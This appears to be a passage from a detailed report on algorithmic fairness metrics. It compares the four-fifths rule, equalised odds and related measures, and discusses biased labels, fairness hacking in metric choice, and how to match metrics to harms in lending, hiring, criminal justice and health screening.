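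The study tested exact parity, not the four-fifths rule. The safest rule, which used a single threshold, detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, so the release rates were 60% and 82%, a ratio of 0.73. Reaching 0.8 while detaining the same number of people would require narrowing the gap from 22 points to about 16, which should reduce safety much less than closing it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that the way to equalise detention rates or false positive rates with the least loss is to use a different risk threshold for each race. A court might, for example, detain white defendants at a 10% risk of violence but Black defendants only at 20%. The researchers point out that a single threshold satisfies another idea of equality, because it holds everyone to the same standard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that the separate thresholds will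 typically not be the best ones for any of the communities concerned. In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white ones were rearrested for violent offences, so detaining fewer high-risk Black defendants could also mean more victims in Black neighbourhoods. However, the crime figures leave out the harm that detention does to defendants and their families.

### Searching among equally accurate models

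All these estimates measure the accuracy or profit lost by repairing one model or risk score. A firm could instead train many models and pick one with a smaller disparity. Training involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order, so the same procedure can produce models that are about equally accurate but select different people.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much models can differ in disparity and accuracy. They used income data from Adult, employment data from Folktables and mortgage data from New York, and compared selection rates for white people with those for everyone else. For each combination of data set and type of model, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on parts of each sample. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20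 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. In most cases, choosing the model with the smallest gap would have reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where it might have reduced accuracy by about five points.

The search can also be cheap. After about 60 models, training one more reduced the expected disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point. The researchers estimate that training about four million small models cost roughly $165 in computing. US discrimination law can make a firm liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves its business equally well. The researchers' stopping rule calculates an upper limit on the expected benefit of training another model, which a firm can use to show a court or regulator why it stopped searching.

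This is good evidence that reducing disparate impact does not always reduce accuracy, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Hays and colleagues call their results illustrative and expect less variation between models trained on the much larger data sets that lenders use. They measured differences in selection rates, so the results do not show how many models would pass the four-fifths rule. They also did not measure error-rate gaps, which might vary just as much between models. Searching among models might therefore also make it possible to satisfy equalised odds with less loss of accuracy.

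Under Zhao and Gordon's bound, any model a search finds must have a demographic parity difference of at least the base-rate gap minus the sum of the two groups' error rates. The lender's model misclassifies 20% of group A and 18% of group B. These error rates add up to 38 points, more than the 20-point base-rate gap, so the bound does not rule out an equally accurate model with equal selection rates. Any model the lender trained that misclassified only 2% of each group would have a demographic parity difference of at least 16 points.

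## When the labels themselves are biased

Every error rate so far counts a prediction as wrong when it differs from the recorded label. If the labels are biased against one group, a model can reproduce that bias and still satisfy equalised odds.

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a job, and 300 in each group are qualified. In the employer's records, all 300 in group A are listed as qualified but only 150 in group B are, because past managers marked down the other 150. The table compares a model that selects the 450 people listed as qualified with one that selects the 600 who are qualified.

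| | Model that matches the records | Model that selects the qualified |
|---|---|---|
| People selected from groups A and B | 300 and 150 | 300 and 300 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equalised odds gap against the records | 0 | 18 points |
| Equalised odds gap against true qualification | 50 points | 0 |

Against the recorded labels, the matching model has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in both groups. Against true qualification, its TPR is 100% in group A but 50% in group B. The other model makes no mistakes about who is qualified, but it selects 150 of the 850 people in group B with negative labels, so its measured FPR is 18% in group B and 0% in group A. An auditor who used these labels and a tolerance of 10 points would fail this model and pass the matching model, even though the matching model discriminates against group B.

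The disparate impact ratio gives the right answer here because the groups are equally qualified and the ratio doesn't depend on the labels. Equalised odds can look easy to satisfy partly because a model is counted as accurate when its predictions match the biased records.

### Labels that record a biased judgement

Hiring data often use managers' past decisions as labels. If managers wrongly rejected people in one group, the measured false positive rate for that group will be wrong for any model that selects some of those people. The measured true positive rate will also be wrong if the model has learned to reject the same people. The disparate impact ratio is still measured correctly because it doesn't use the labels, and a low ratio may be the only sign of the managers' bias.

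In practice, an auditor rarely knows who was truly qualified. Audit studies avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious applications with one trait assigned at random, so that the groups are equally qualified by design. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses an age discrimination study that sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 US job openings. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65, a ratio of 0.75.

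The researchers trained models to predict callbacks, as a firm automating the decision might. They then tried a common repair, which deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. Finally, they corrected the test labels. They estimated how much being younger raised each applicant's chance of a callback, then took callbacks from some younger applicants and gave them to some older ones until the rates were equal.

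The table shows the random forest's FPR for younger applicants minus its FPR for older ones. A positive figure means the errors favour younger applicants.

| Training data | Test labels | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Original | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalised by deletion | Corrected | 4.2 points |
| Corrected | Corrected | 1.7 points |

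The common repair seems to have made the model slightly favour older applicants when judged by the original labels, but the model still favours younger ones when judged by the corrected labels. For a neural network, the gap on the corrected labels was 9.5 points. When the researchers resampled the data to double the employers' discrimination, the random forest's gap was −3.8 points on the original labels and 13.3 on the corrected ones.

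The sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback, so the corrected labels are estimates, and because the models ranked applicants only a little better than chance. The correction is also meant to change the labels that age influenced most, but the published algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants with the smallest estimated age effect. This may be a misprint, or the correction may not work as described. Comparing the models' selection rates would be a simpler check, since the study's design makes the age groups equally qualified.

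### Labels that stand in for something else

A proxy label records something easier to measure than the outcome that matters, such as an arrest in place of a crime. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that health systems use to find patients who need extra help. The tool predicts the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill they are. But as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so their care costs more.

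*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the tool predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Equal accuracy differs from equalised odds, but any error rate that uses cost as the label would miss the same problem.

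Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that a better label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The manufacturer confirmed the original study's finding on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with the number of active chronic conditions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national data partly address this objection, but they don't cover other companies' tools.

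A proxy distorts both the TPR and the FPR when its relationship to the real outcome differs between groups. The disparate impact ratio is still measured correctly, but a ratio of 1 would not show that the programme was fair. If one group is sicker on average, equal enrolment rates would leave more of its sick members without help.

### Outcomes that past decisions hid or changed

Some outcomes are known only for people an earlier decision-maker selected. Suppose the employer in the worked example had hired 300 qualified people from group A and 150 from group B, and kept records only on those 450. On those records, a model that would hire the same people again has a TPR of 100% in both groups and a disparate impact ratio of 1, because it selects everyone in the data. Among all 2,000 applicants, the ratio is 0.5 and group B's true TPR is 50%.

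The employer can correct the ratio by counting every applicant. To correct the TPR, it would need to know how the people it rejected would have performed. A lender could get this information by approving some refused applicants at random, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think banks are highly unlikely to do this regularly (*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, 2021).

Past decisions can also change the outcome itself. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) gives the example of a school district that uses a model to decide which students need a tutor. The label is whether a student failed, but some students passed only because they already had a tutor. Among students who needed a tutor, 60% of minority students had one, compared with 40% of majority students. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those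 who passed, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly.

The table covers 100 students from each group who would fail without a tutor. It assumes tutoring keeps 80% of such students from failing, and the other figures follow from the paper's assumptions.

| | Minority group | Majority group |
|---|---|---|
| Already had a tutor | 60 | 40 |
| Passed because of the tutor | 48 | 32 |
| Failed | 52 | 68 |
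| Flagged by the model | 46 | 58 |

If the district gave tutors only to flagged students, the share of minority students in need who got one would fall from 60% to 46%, while the majority's share would rise from 40% to 58%. The more effective the tutoring, the wider the gap. Mishler and colleagues therefore propose "counterfactual equalised odds", which compares predictions with what would have happened without a tutor. The district cannot observe that outcome for students who had a tutor, so it would have to estimate it from similar students who did not. This works only if its data include the factors that affected both tutoring and results.

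### When equal opportunity corrects for biased labels

A fairness constraint can sometimes lead to the right model even when the labels are wrong. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied a procedure that learns only from biased records. It selects, from the models that satisfy equal opportunity on those records, the one that contradicts the fewest labels.

Suppose managers had wrongly marked down 200 of the 300 qualified people in group B, and nothing in the applications distinguished those 200 from the other 100. Without a constraint, the procedure would reject everyone in group B, because that contradicts only 100 labels, whereas selecting all 300 qualified people contradicts 200. Equal opportunity requires the same TPR in both groups, so rejecting everyone in group B would also mean rejecting the 300 qualified people in group A, which would contradict another 300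 labels. The procedure instead selects all 300 qualified people in each group, which is correct.

This works because marking people down at random leaves the measured TPR unchanged. The right model selects all 100 people in group B who still have positive labels, so its measured TPR is 100% in both groups. Equalised odds would rule this model out, because the 200 people managers marked down would count as false positives. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) gives the general rule that a model's error rates on biased data are combinations of its true error rates. Here, group B's measured FPR is calculated over both unqualified people and the qualified people who were marked down.

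Blum and Stangl's proof requires several conditions:

- The groups have the same true base rate, and the best possible model selects the same share of each and makes errors equally often in both.
- Only group B's records are biased, and whether managers mark down a qualified person does not depend on anything else about them.
- Group B is not too large, the outcome is not too hard to predict, and the bias is not too severe in combination with these.

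The last condition has an exact form. Let r be group B's share of the population, e the best model's error rate and v the share of group B's positive labels that managers turn negative. If false labels are the only fault, equal opportunity recovers the best model when:

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2v) − e] > 0

The first term reflects how many more labels the procedure would contradict by rejecting people in group A whom the best model selects. The second term is the equivalent for group B and becomes negative when the bias is severe. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best model is wrong less than a third of the time, the condition holds for any v below 1.

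Equal opportunity also recovers the best model, under similar conditions, when some of group B's positive records are missing. Equalised odds works in that case too, because randomly deleting records that share a label changes neither error rate. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity fails under both kinds of bias, but their counterexample covers only missing records, which lower group B's measured selection rate. False labels don't affect selection rates, so with false labels alone, by a calculation done for this report, a parity constraint recovers the best model under the same condition as equal opportunity.

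The requirement that managers mark people down at random is demanding. If they marked down graduates of certain colleges, for instance, a model could learn the pattern. In the worked example, the model that matches the records has a measured TPR of 100% in both groups and contradicts no labels, so the procedure would choose it, and equal opportunity would give group B no protection.

### Why the statistics cannot reveal the cause

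The assumption of equal base rates has to come from outside the records. If only 150 people in group B had really been qualified, the employer's records would be the same, and so would every metric calculated from them.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a similar problem remains even when labels are correct. They considered tests that use only the label, the group, and the prediction or score, which include both equalised odds and the disparate impact ratio. They then constructed two situations that produce identical statistics. Applied to lending, the situations are:

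- **Profiling by group.** The lender knows each applicant's group and has a measure of their financial activity. That measure is related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds 1 to the measure for members of group A and subtracts 1 for members of group B.
- **Scoring by income.** An applicant's chance of repaying depends only on income, which tends to be higher in group A. The most accurate score is simply income, on a suitable scale, and the lender ignores group.

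An applicant from group A has a score of 1, and one from group B has a score of −1. Under profiling, their financial activity is identical and their scores differ only because of group membership. Under income scoring, one earns more than the other. But each group has the same distribution of scores in both situations, and each score corresponds to the same chance of repayment. Any test that uses only labels, groups and scores must therefore give the same result for both lenders.

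Neither score satisfies equalised odds, and the same correction is applied to both, subtracting 1 from scores in group A and adding 1 to scores in group B. The correction removes the use of group membership under profiling but introduces it under income scoring, where a member of group B then gets a higher score than a member of group A with the same income. Hardt and colleagues conclude that passing such a test does not prove a model fair, and failing does not prove it unfair. More data about applicants would not settle the question without assumptions about what causes what.

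### Do error-rate metrics preserve bias?

Wachter and colleagues argue that anyone who chooses equalised odds treats the disparities in the labels as acceptable. They make the same argument about every metric that a perfect predictor of the labels always satisfies, because such a predictor repeats those disparities. They call these metrics "bias preserving" and count 13 among the 20 in a 2018 review, including equalised odds and equal opportunity but not demographic parity.

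Wachter and colleagues argue that equalised odds is a kind of conditional parity, because it requires equal selection rates among people with the same label. If a firm required equal selection rates only among people with the same salary, it would have to explain why salary was the right basis for comparison. They want it to justify the label in the same way. If the label is whether past recruits passed probation, for example, some may have failed because of a hostile workplace. They think the choice matters more when a firm uses a metric to make decisions than when it uses one only to investigate a model. They also tie the need for justification to EU discrimination law.

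The term "bias preserving" covers even differences that most people would accept, because Wachter and colleagues define bias neutrally, as any systematic preference for giving one group positive decisions. Equalised odds allows a model to copy the disparity in its labels but does not require it to. McNamara's formula shows that if an imperfect model has equal error rates across groups, its selection rates differ less between groups than the base rates in its labels do.

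Another reply is that some labels are reliable. Whether a borrower repaid is a recorded event, not a manager's opinion, and Hardt and colleagues say that a predictor that matches actual defaults "can hardly be considered discriminatory". But a record of missed payments can be accurate even if the borrower missed them because discrimination had kept their wages low. Even with a better label, lenders would still have to decide whether to take that discrimination into account.

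Equal selection rates can also hurt the people they are meant to help. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that blindly enforcing parity in lending could give loans to people who cannot repay them, which would lead to more bankruptcies in disadvantaged groups. In the tutoring example, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students need a tutor, and the model flags about 25% and 20% of them, respectively. Equalising those rates would move tutors away from minority students, who are twice as likely to need one and whom the model already serves less well.

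Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on parity. But base rates are also calculated from the labels. In the hiring example, the check would show base rates of 30% and 15%, which would suggest that equal selection is unfair to group A, although the groups are equally qualified.

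## How researchers and organisations choose a metric

When a model passes one fairness metric and fails another, whoever picks the metric also decides whether the model passes. A team could pick equalised odds, or any other metric, because its model already satisfies it. Several studies show that this is possible, and some argue that commercial pressure encourages it. Evidence that teams actually do it is much weaker.

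### Picking the metric that passes

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares selective reporting of fairness results to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports only the statistically significant ones. A company might calculate many metrics and report only those its model passes, or it might keep one metric but add and drop characteristics, such as age or marital status, until it gets the result it wants.

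Of the five random forests that Cohen-Inger and colleagues trained before mitigation, two have an equalised odds gap below 0.1 and three pass the four-fifths rule. Only one meets both criteria, but a company free to report either metric could present four of the five as fair.

Meding and Hagendorff simulated a model that was 70 percentage points more accurate for one group than for the other. Several metrics showed the problem, but the differences in selection rates and in "average odds" did not. They calculated average odds with AI Fairness 360, which lets gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

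They also trained a model on MEPS, the US health-care survey that Narla used. Of 12 metrics, eight indicated bias against Black people and four against white people. Every metric was counted as showing bias against one group or the other, so some of these gaps may be too small to matter.

The MEPS data contain 134 yes-or-no characteristics. At the usual 5% significance level, a company that tested all of them would expect about seven false alarms even if its model treated every group alike. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which widens every confidence interval. The table shows the effect on three gaps between racial groups, in percentage points.

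| Metric | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Overall error rate | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Selection rate | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

After the correction, only the selection-rate gap is clearly different from zero, although the equal opportunity gap is larger. The equal opportunity estimate is less certain because it uses only people with positive labels. If a company counts "no significant gap" as a pass, that uncertainty alone makes equal opportunity easier to pass.

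The correction protects against false accusations, but it can also help a company that hopes to find no gaps. The more characteristics such a company tests, the wider its intervals become and the fewer gaps it has to report. A stricter rule, which passes a model only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, would remove this advantage because wider intervals would make passing harder.

### Passing without changing the metric

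A team can also keep equalised odds and change how it evaluates the model. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, built models in 61,440 ways to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways, which combined three choices:

- whether to compare every racial group separately or only white people with everyone else;
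- whether to leave certain racial groups out of the test data;
- whether to use all the test data or one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens.

For 94.5% of the models, the equalised odds gap varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.64 in the standard evaluation and zero in the most favourable one.

Much of this range probably comes from tiny groups, as in Narla's COMPAS results. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. Merging small groups can therefore be a sensible way to reduce noise, but it can also hide a real disparity, and readers can't tell from the final score which has happened. The study measured only equalised odds, so it can't show whether that metric is easier to manipulate than the disparate impact ratio.

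Selection rates can mislead in a similar way. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using Fairlearn to narrow the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test records. The last column of the table comes from the split on which logistic regression had its smallest gap.

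| Model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on one split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

Logistic regression had by far the largest gap on average, but it looked like the fairest model on that one split. The term "D-hacking" (discrimination hacking) covers both careless teams that test only once and dishonest teams that test ten times and report the best result. A firm that searches thousands of models for the smallest gap, as in the approach Hays and colleagues studied, runs the same risk unless it measures the chosen model again on fresh data.

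The choice of test population matters too. Black and colleagues trained and tested the same types of model on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. The random forest looked fairest in Suffolk County, but the support vector machine had the smallest gap in the new area.

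Readers of published research often can't tell whether a result comes from a lucky split of the data. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 papers on mitigation, 324 of which included experiments. Only 143 of these reported how many times the researchers had repeated the experiment on different splits.

### Incentives and motives

Meding and Hagendorff argue that commercial or social pressure to present a model as unbiased may lead developers to adjust its results superficially. Black and colleagues suggest that a firm might exploit a favourable split to avoid paying for a thorough search or giving up any accuracy. Neither paper studied how a real firm made its decisions.

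The choice of metric can affect profit. In Hardt and colleagues' study of credit scores, the lender kept far more of its profit under equal opportunity than under demographic parity. We cannot infer a lender's motive from its choice of equal opportunity alone, because a lender that cares only about profit would prefer it, but so might one that wants creditworthy people in every group to have the same chance of a loan.

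The dispute over COMPAS is similarly ambiguous. Meding and Hagendorff call it arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but acknowledge that they cannot say either side did it intentionally. ProPublica and the developer each cited a metric that supported its position, but both metrics are reasonable. ProPublica's shows who suffers from the tool's mistakes, and the developer's shows whether a score means the same thing for every group.

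### What researchers choose

Equalised odds is not among the most common metrics in Hort and colleagues' counts, which cover papers found up to July 2022. We would expect it to be more common if researchers usually picked it because it is easier to satisfy.

| Metric | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 136 |
| Equal opportunity | 91 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 60 |
| Equalised odds | 51 |

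The papers used 109 different metrics in total, but 45% of the papers with experiments used only one. A reader of such a paper can't tell whether the mitigation method made another metric worse.

The counts don't explain why researchers chose these metrics. Researchers who propose a mitigation method also have different incentives from a company defending its model. They need a gap large enough to reduce, so a metric the original model fails may suit them better than one it already passes.

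Habit explains at least some choices. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams that had presented work in 2021 and 2022 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, why they used differences rather than ratios. All five said they had followed earlier papers. The sample is small, and the question was about the scale, not the metric. But using differences by convention can make equalised odds look easier to satisfy.

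Practitioners also follow convention. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that AI experts tend to favour metrics that are popular and easy to implement. Experts sometimes take a metric from their organisation's standard set or reuse one from a previous evaluation. A metric that is easy to implement can still be hard to satisfy. For example, the disparate impact ratio is simple to calculate because it needs no labels, but a model can still fail it badly. Its 0.8 cut-off is also conventional, and Raghavan and Kim note that people use it to judge whether a tool complies with discrimination law.

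### What practitioners say

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries. Interviewees reported unclear definitions of fairness, little support for metrics and too little time, which suggests that many practitioners have a more basic problem than choosing a convenient metric. Model performance, deadlines and unfinished features often took priority over fairness.

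Two other interview studies covered larger companies. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies, and *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) on interviews with 11 people who build recommender systems at big technology companies. All three studies examined working practices and needs, and none was designed to test whether teams choose a metric because their model will pass it.

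Interviews may also be a poor way to find out how common fairness hacking is, because anyone who has done it has a reason not to admit it. In the 2018 study, the researchers had to reassure worried contacts that they would not link findings to particular people, teams or companies. If interviewees don't mention fairness hacking, that is only weak evidence that it is rare.

Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving many teams the same task, varying at random which metric the model passes, and checking whether the teams' preferred metric changes with it. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) uses part of this approach, inferring people's preferences among seven metrics from the job-matching models they select.

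### LinkedIn's choice

Few companies explain their choice of metric publicly, but staff at LinkedIn, the professional networking site, have done so in a conference paper. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) report that the company uses predictive parity when its models allocate scarce opportunities, such as places in a recruiter's search results. Under this metric, the outcome should be equally common in every group among people with the same score. The company chose neither equalised odds nor demographic parity.

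Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues mainly argue that AI engineers don't know each product well enough to trade one idea of fairness against another. LinkedIn therefore aims for models that treat equally qualified people equally, and tries to correct unequal outcomes through product design. It might tell a recruiter, for example, that a search has returned few women. The researchers admit that this metric may preserve the status quo and could even harm under-represented groups, but they call it a "conscious choice".

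LinkedIn does not give ease of passing as a reason for its choice. But predictive parity can be easy to satisfy even when base rates differ. The model in Darapaneni and colleagues' simulation met it by construction but failed both equalised odds and the four-fifths rule. LinkedIn's choice is therefore equally consistent with wanting an easy metric and with believing its stated reasons.

### What people choose when they have nothing to gain

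Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a model that rates applicants' credit. The participants chose which characteristics to protect, which metric to use for each and how much unfairness to allow. They acted as potential applicants, so they had no reason to want the model to pass.

They made 128 choices of metric. They chose equal opportunity 20 times, equalised odds 10 times and demographic parity not at all. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular, with 31 choices. It measures whether a person's result would change if only the protected characteristic did. Another 28 choices were custom metrics, mostly combinations of existing ones.

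Participants who picked equalised odds often wanted everyone treated fairly, whether or not they deserved good credit. Five chose it to protect foreign workers and allowed an average gap of 3.2%. That limit is much stricter than the customary 10%, and the lender in the worked example, with a gap of 5 points, would fail it. Participants chose metrics that matched their sense of fairness, so the study provides no evidence about how easy each metric is to pass, but it does show that equalised odds can appeal to people who gain nothing when a model passes.

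The sample of 26 participants is too small to represent the public, and people might choose differently for jobs or health care. Twenty of the participants used different metrics for different characteristics, so an organisation that does the same is not necessarily choosing metrics just because it can pass them.

### The case for an achievable metric

Organisations can legitimately prefer a metric because they can measure it or because satisfying it leaves them with a more useful model. An employer without labels for rejected applicants can't calculate error rates. When base rates differ, a team that insisted on both exact parity and exact equalised odds would have to reject every useful model.

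Another argument is that organisations may stop testing if no useful model can meet the standard. This is plausible, because practitioners already neglect fairness when they are short of time. But the problems Boufaied and colleagues describe include vague definitions and tight deadlines, which are different from overly strict standards. Clearer standards might increase testing even if they were demanding.

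The cost of meeting a fairness target is a better reason to relax the target than to leave the metric out of a report. A bank that has recorded its decisions and applicants' groups can calculate its disparate impact ratio with little extra work. It might decide that raising the ratio from 0.7 to 1 would mean making too many bad loans, and aim for 0.8 instead. Other people can judge that decision if the bank publishes the ratio, but not if it reports only equalised odds because its model meets that standard.

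### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their testing plans in advance and record every analysis they run. Meding and Hagendorff want developers to choose the metric and the protected characteristics beforehand and give ethical reasons for their choice.

A plan should start with the harm. A lender worried about refusing creditworthy people could commit to measuring the TPR gap, and one worried about burdening people with unaffordable debt could commit to the FPR gap. Given how much Simson and colleagues could change a model's score, the plan also needs to fix:

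- the groups, and the smallest group the lender will assess;
- the test data;
- the formula, including whether it uses a ratio or a difference;
- the tolerance.

Black and colleagues acknowledge that registration has important limits outside experiments. For instance, a firm may already know how its model performs when it registers the plan. A regulator could instead test the model on hypothetical applicants that the firm has never seen. Developers can gradually tailor models even to a hidden test, so the regulator would need to change the applicants regularly.

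Experts disagree about whether to report every metric. Meding and Hagendorff warn that metrics can contradict one another because they express different ideas of fairness, and suggest reporting only those with a sound justification. But they also say a full list can reveal hidden moral assumptions, as long as the developer explains why it dismissed some of the results.

Publishing the counts would avoid much of this problem. The table for the lender in the worked example needs only eight, four for each group. Readers can use them to calculate the base rates, the selection rates, both error rates, and the differences and ratios between groups. The base rates help readers judge whether a low disparate impact ratio comes mainly from the labels or from the model's errors. Counts cannot show whether the labels are biased, so the organisation also has to explain where the labels came from.

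Readers also need to know how uncertain the results are. In 2023, Meding and Hagendorff knew of no standard fairness package that calculated confidence intervals by default. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes calculating the smallest disparity that a test could detect in a group of a given size. If a test could detect only gaps above 20 points, finding no gap would not show that a model meets a 10-point tolerance.

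An organisation may still have a good reason to change its metric, such as discovering that its labels are biased. It should then explain the change and publish results under the old and new metrics, using the same data. If a lender switched to equalised odds after failing the four-fifths rule, readers would see that failure alongside the new result.

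## Matching the metric to the harm and to the law

A team can fix its test plan in advance, publish all its counts and still measure the wrong thing. A choice of metric is easier to defend if it starts with the people a bad decision would hurt. One workable procedure has four steps:

1. Name who is harmed and how. A lender harms a creditworthy applicant by refusing a loan, while a court harms a harmless defendant by ordering detention.
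2. Ask whether the label can be trusted. Find out who recorded it, for which people, and whether it stands in for something else.
3. Ask why the base rates differ. The cause may be biased labels, the way applicants were recruited, past injustice, or a difference that properly matters to the decision.
4. Choose the metric that measures the harm from step 1, unless steps 2 and 3 give a reason not to.

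| Harm | Rate to compare between groups |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker refuses someone who qualifies | True positive rate (equal opportunity) |
| The decision-maker wrongly treats someone as a risk | False positive rate |
| A group misses out on a scarce good, or the label is untrustworthy | Selection rate |

Full equalised odds suits decisions in which false positives and false negatives both hurt the person concerned. If only one kind of error does, requiring equal rates of the other makes the criterion harder to satisfy and protects few people.

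### Lending, hiring, reoffending and health

In lending, equalised odds is a reasonable choice because wrongly refusing a loan and granting one that the borrower can't repay both hurt applicants, and repayment records are fairly reliable labels, at least for people who received loans. But it can miss exclusion from credit, since a perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds even if it approves a smaller share of a group with a lower repayment rate. If discrimination had reduced that group's wages, and the low wages had reduced its repayment rate, equalised odds would not detect this. A lender concerned about this could also publish its approval rates and offer smaller loans that more people can repay.

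There is reason to compare selection rates in hiring, because jobs are scarce and labels often come from past managers. If those managers were biased, equalised odds would treat the qualified people they wrongly marked down as unqualified, even if it looks easier to satisfy. Selection rates mislead when groups of applicants differ in something the job plainly requires, so a hospital hiring nurses could compare rates among licensed applicants only. It would then have to justify using the licence as the basis for comparison, as Wachter and colleagues want users of "bias preserving" metrics to justify their labels.

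For a defendant who would not reoffend, the harm is wrongful suspicion, so the relevant metric is the false positive rate (FPR). But reoffending is usually measured by arrests, which depend on where police patrol. In a lightly policed group, more offenders escape arrest and are recorded as not having reoffended. If the tool flags them, they count as false positives, which raises the group's measured FPR. When two groups have equal measured FPRs, the true FPR could therefore be higher in the heavily policed group.

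Equal detention rates may be easier for a court to achieve, because it only has to change thresholds and needs no labels. But they do not measure how many of the people detained in each group would have done nothing wrong if released. A small gap in false positive rates is not always reassuring either. In Camp's hypothetical county, the gap shrank because police arrested more low-risk Black residents.

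Health screening usually calls for equal opportunity, because a missed illness tends to do more harm than an unnecessary check-up. The label needs to be chosen with particular care. Medical spending, for example, understates illness in groups that receive less treatment.

A programme can also harm one group while selecting both at equal rates. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in group A and 150 of 1,000 in group B are ill, and a programme has 450 places. If it enrols 225 people from each group, ill people first, the disparate impact ratio is 1. But 75 ill people in group A go without help, while 75 healthy people in group B get places.

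### Whether either metric defines fairness

The procedure assumes only that each metric measures a particular harm. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether any metric does more than that.

The best argument for equal error rates is that they respect relevant differences between people. Someone who would repay has a claim to a loan that someone who would default does not. Equalised odds lets a lender act on that difference, but not make mistakes more often about one group than another. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a related view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas error rates concern what to do, and fairness is mainly about what to do. A decision-maker who accepts more false positives to avoid false negatives has judged false negatives to be worse. If that balance differs by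 group, Hellman treats it as a sign of unfairness, but not as proof.

The case for equal selection rates is strongest where injustice caused the relevant differences between groups. If discrimination has held down a group's wages, a lender that approves fewer people from that group adds to their disadvantage, even if its predictions are accurate. Raghavan and Kim call tests of selection rates "aspirational", because the tests direct attention to a world without significant differences between groups and require employers to explain the differences that exist. Equal selection rates may also help to remove the causes of these differences. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, cite a model by Hu and Chen in which imposing parity in a temporary labour market leads to a fair long-run outcome in the permanent one.

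Other critics reject both metrics as definitions of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), imagines two rooms of people who each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A model predicts heads whenever the chance is above half. It uses all the relevant information and ignores which room a person is in, so it seems perfectly fair to everyone. The table gives invented numbers for two rooms of 100 people.

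| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 with a 90% chance, 50 with a 10% chance | 50 with a 60% chance, 50 with a 40% chance |
| Expected heads | 50 | 50 |
| People predicted to get heads | 50 | 50 |
| Expected TPR | 90% | 60% |
| Expected FPR | 10% | 40% |

The model has an equalised odds gap of 30 points, although the base rates are equal. If more people in one room had coins that favoured heads, the model would fail parity too. Hedden concludes that, of the statistical criteria he considers, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

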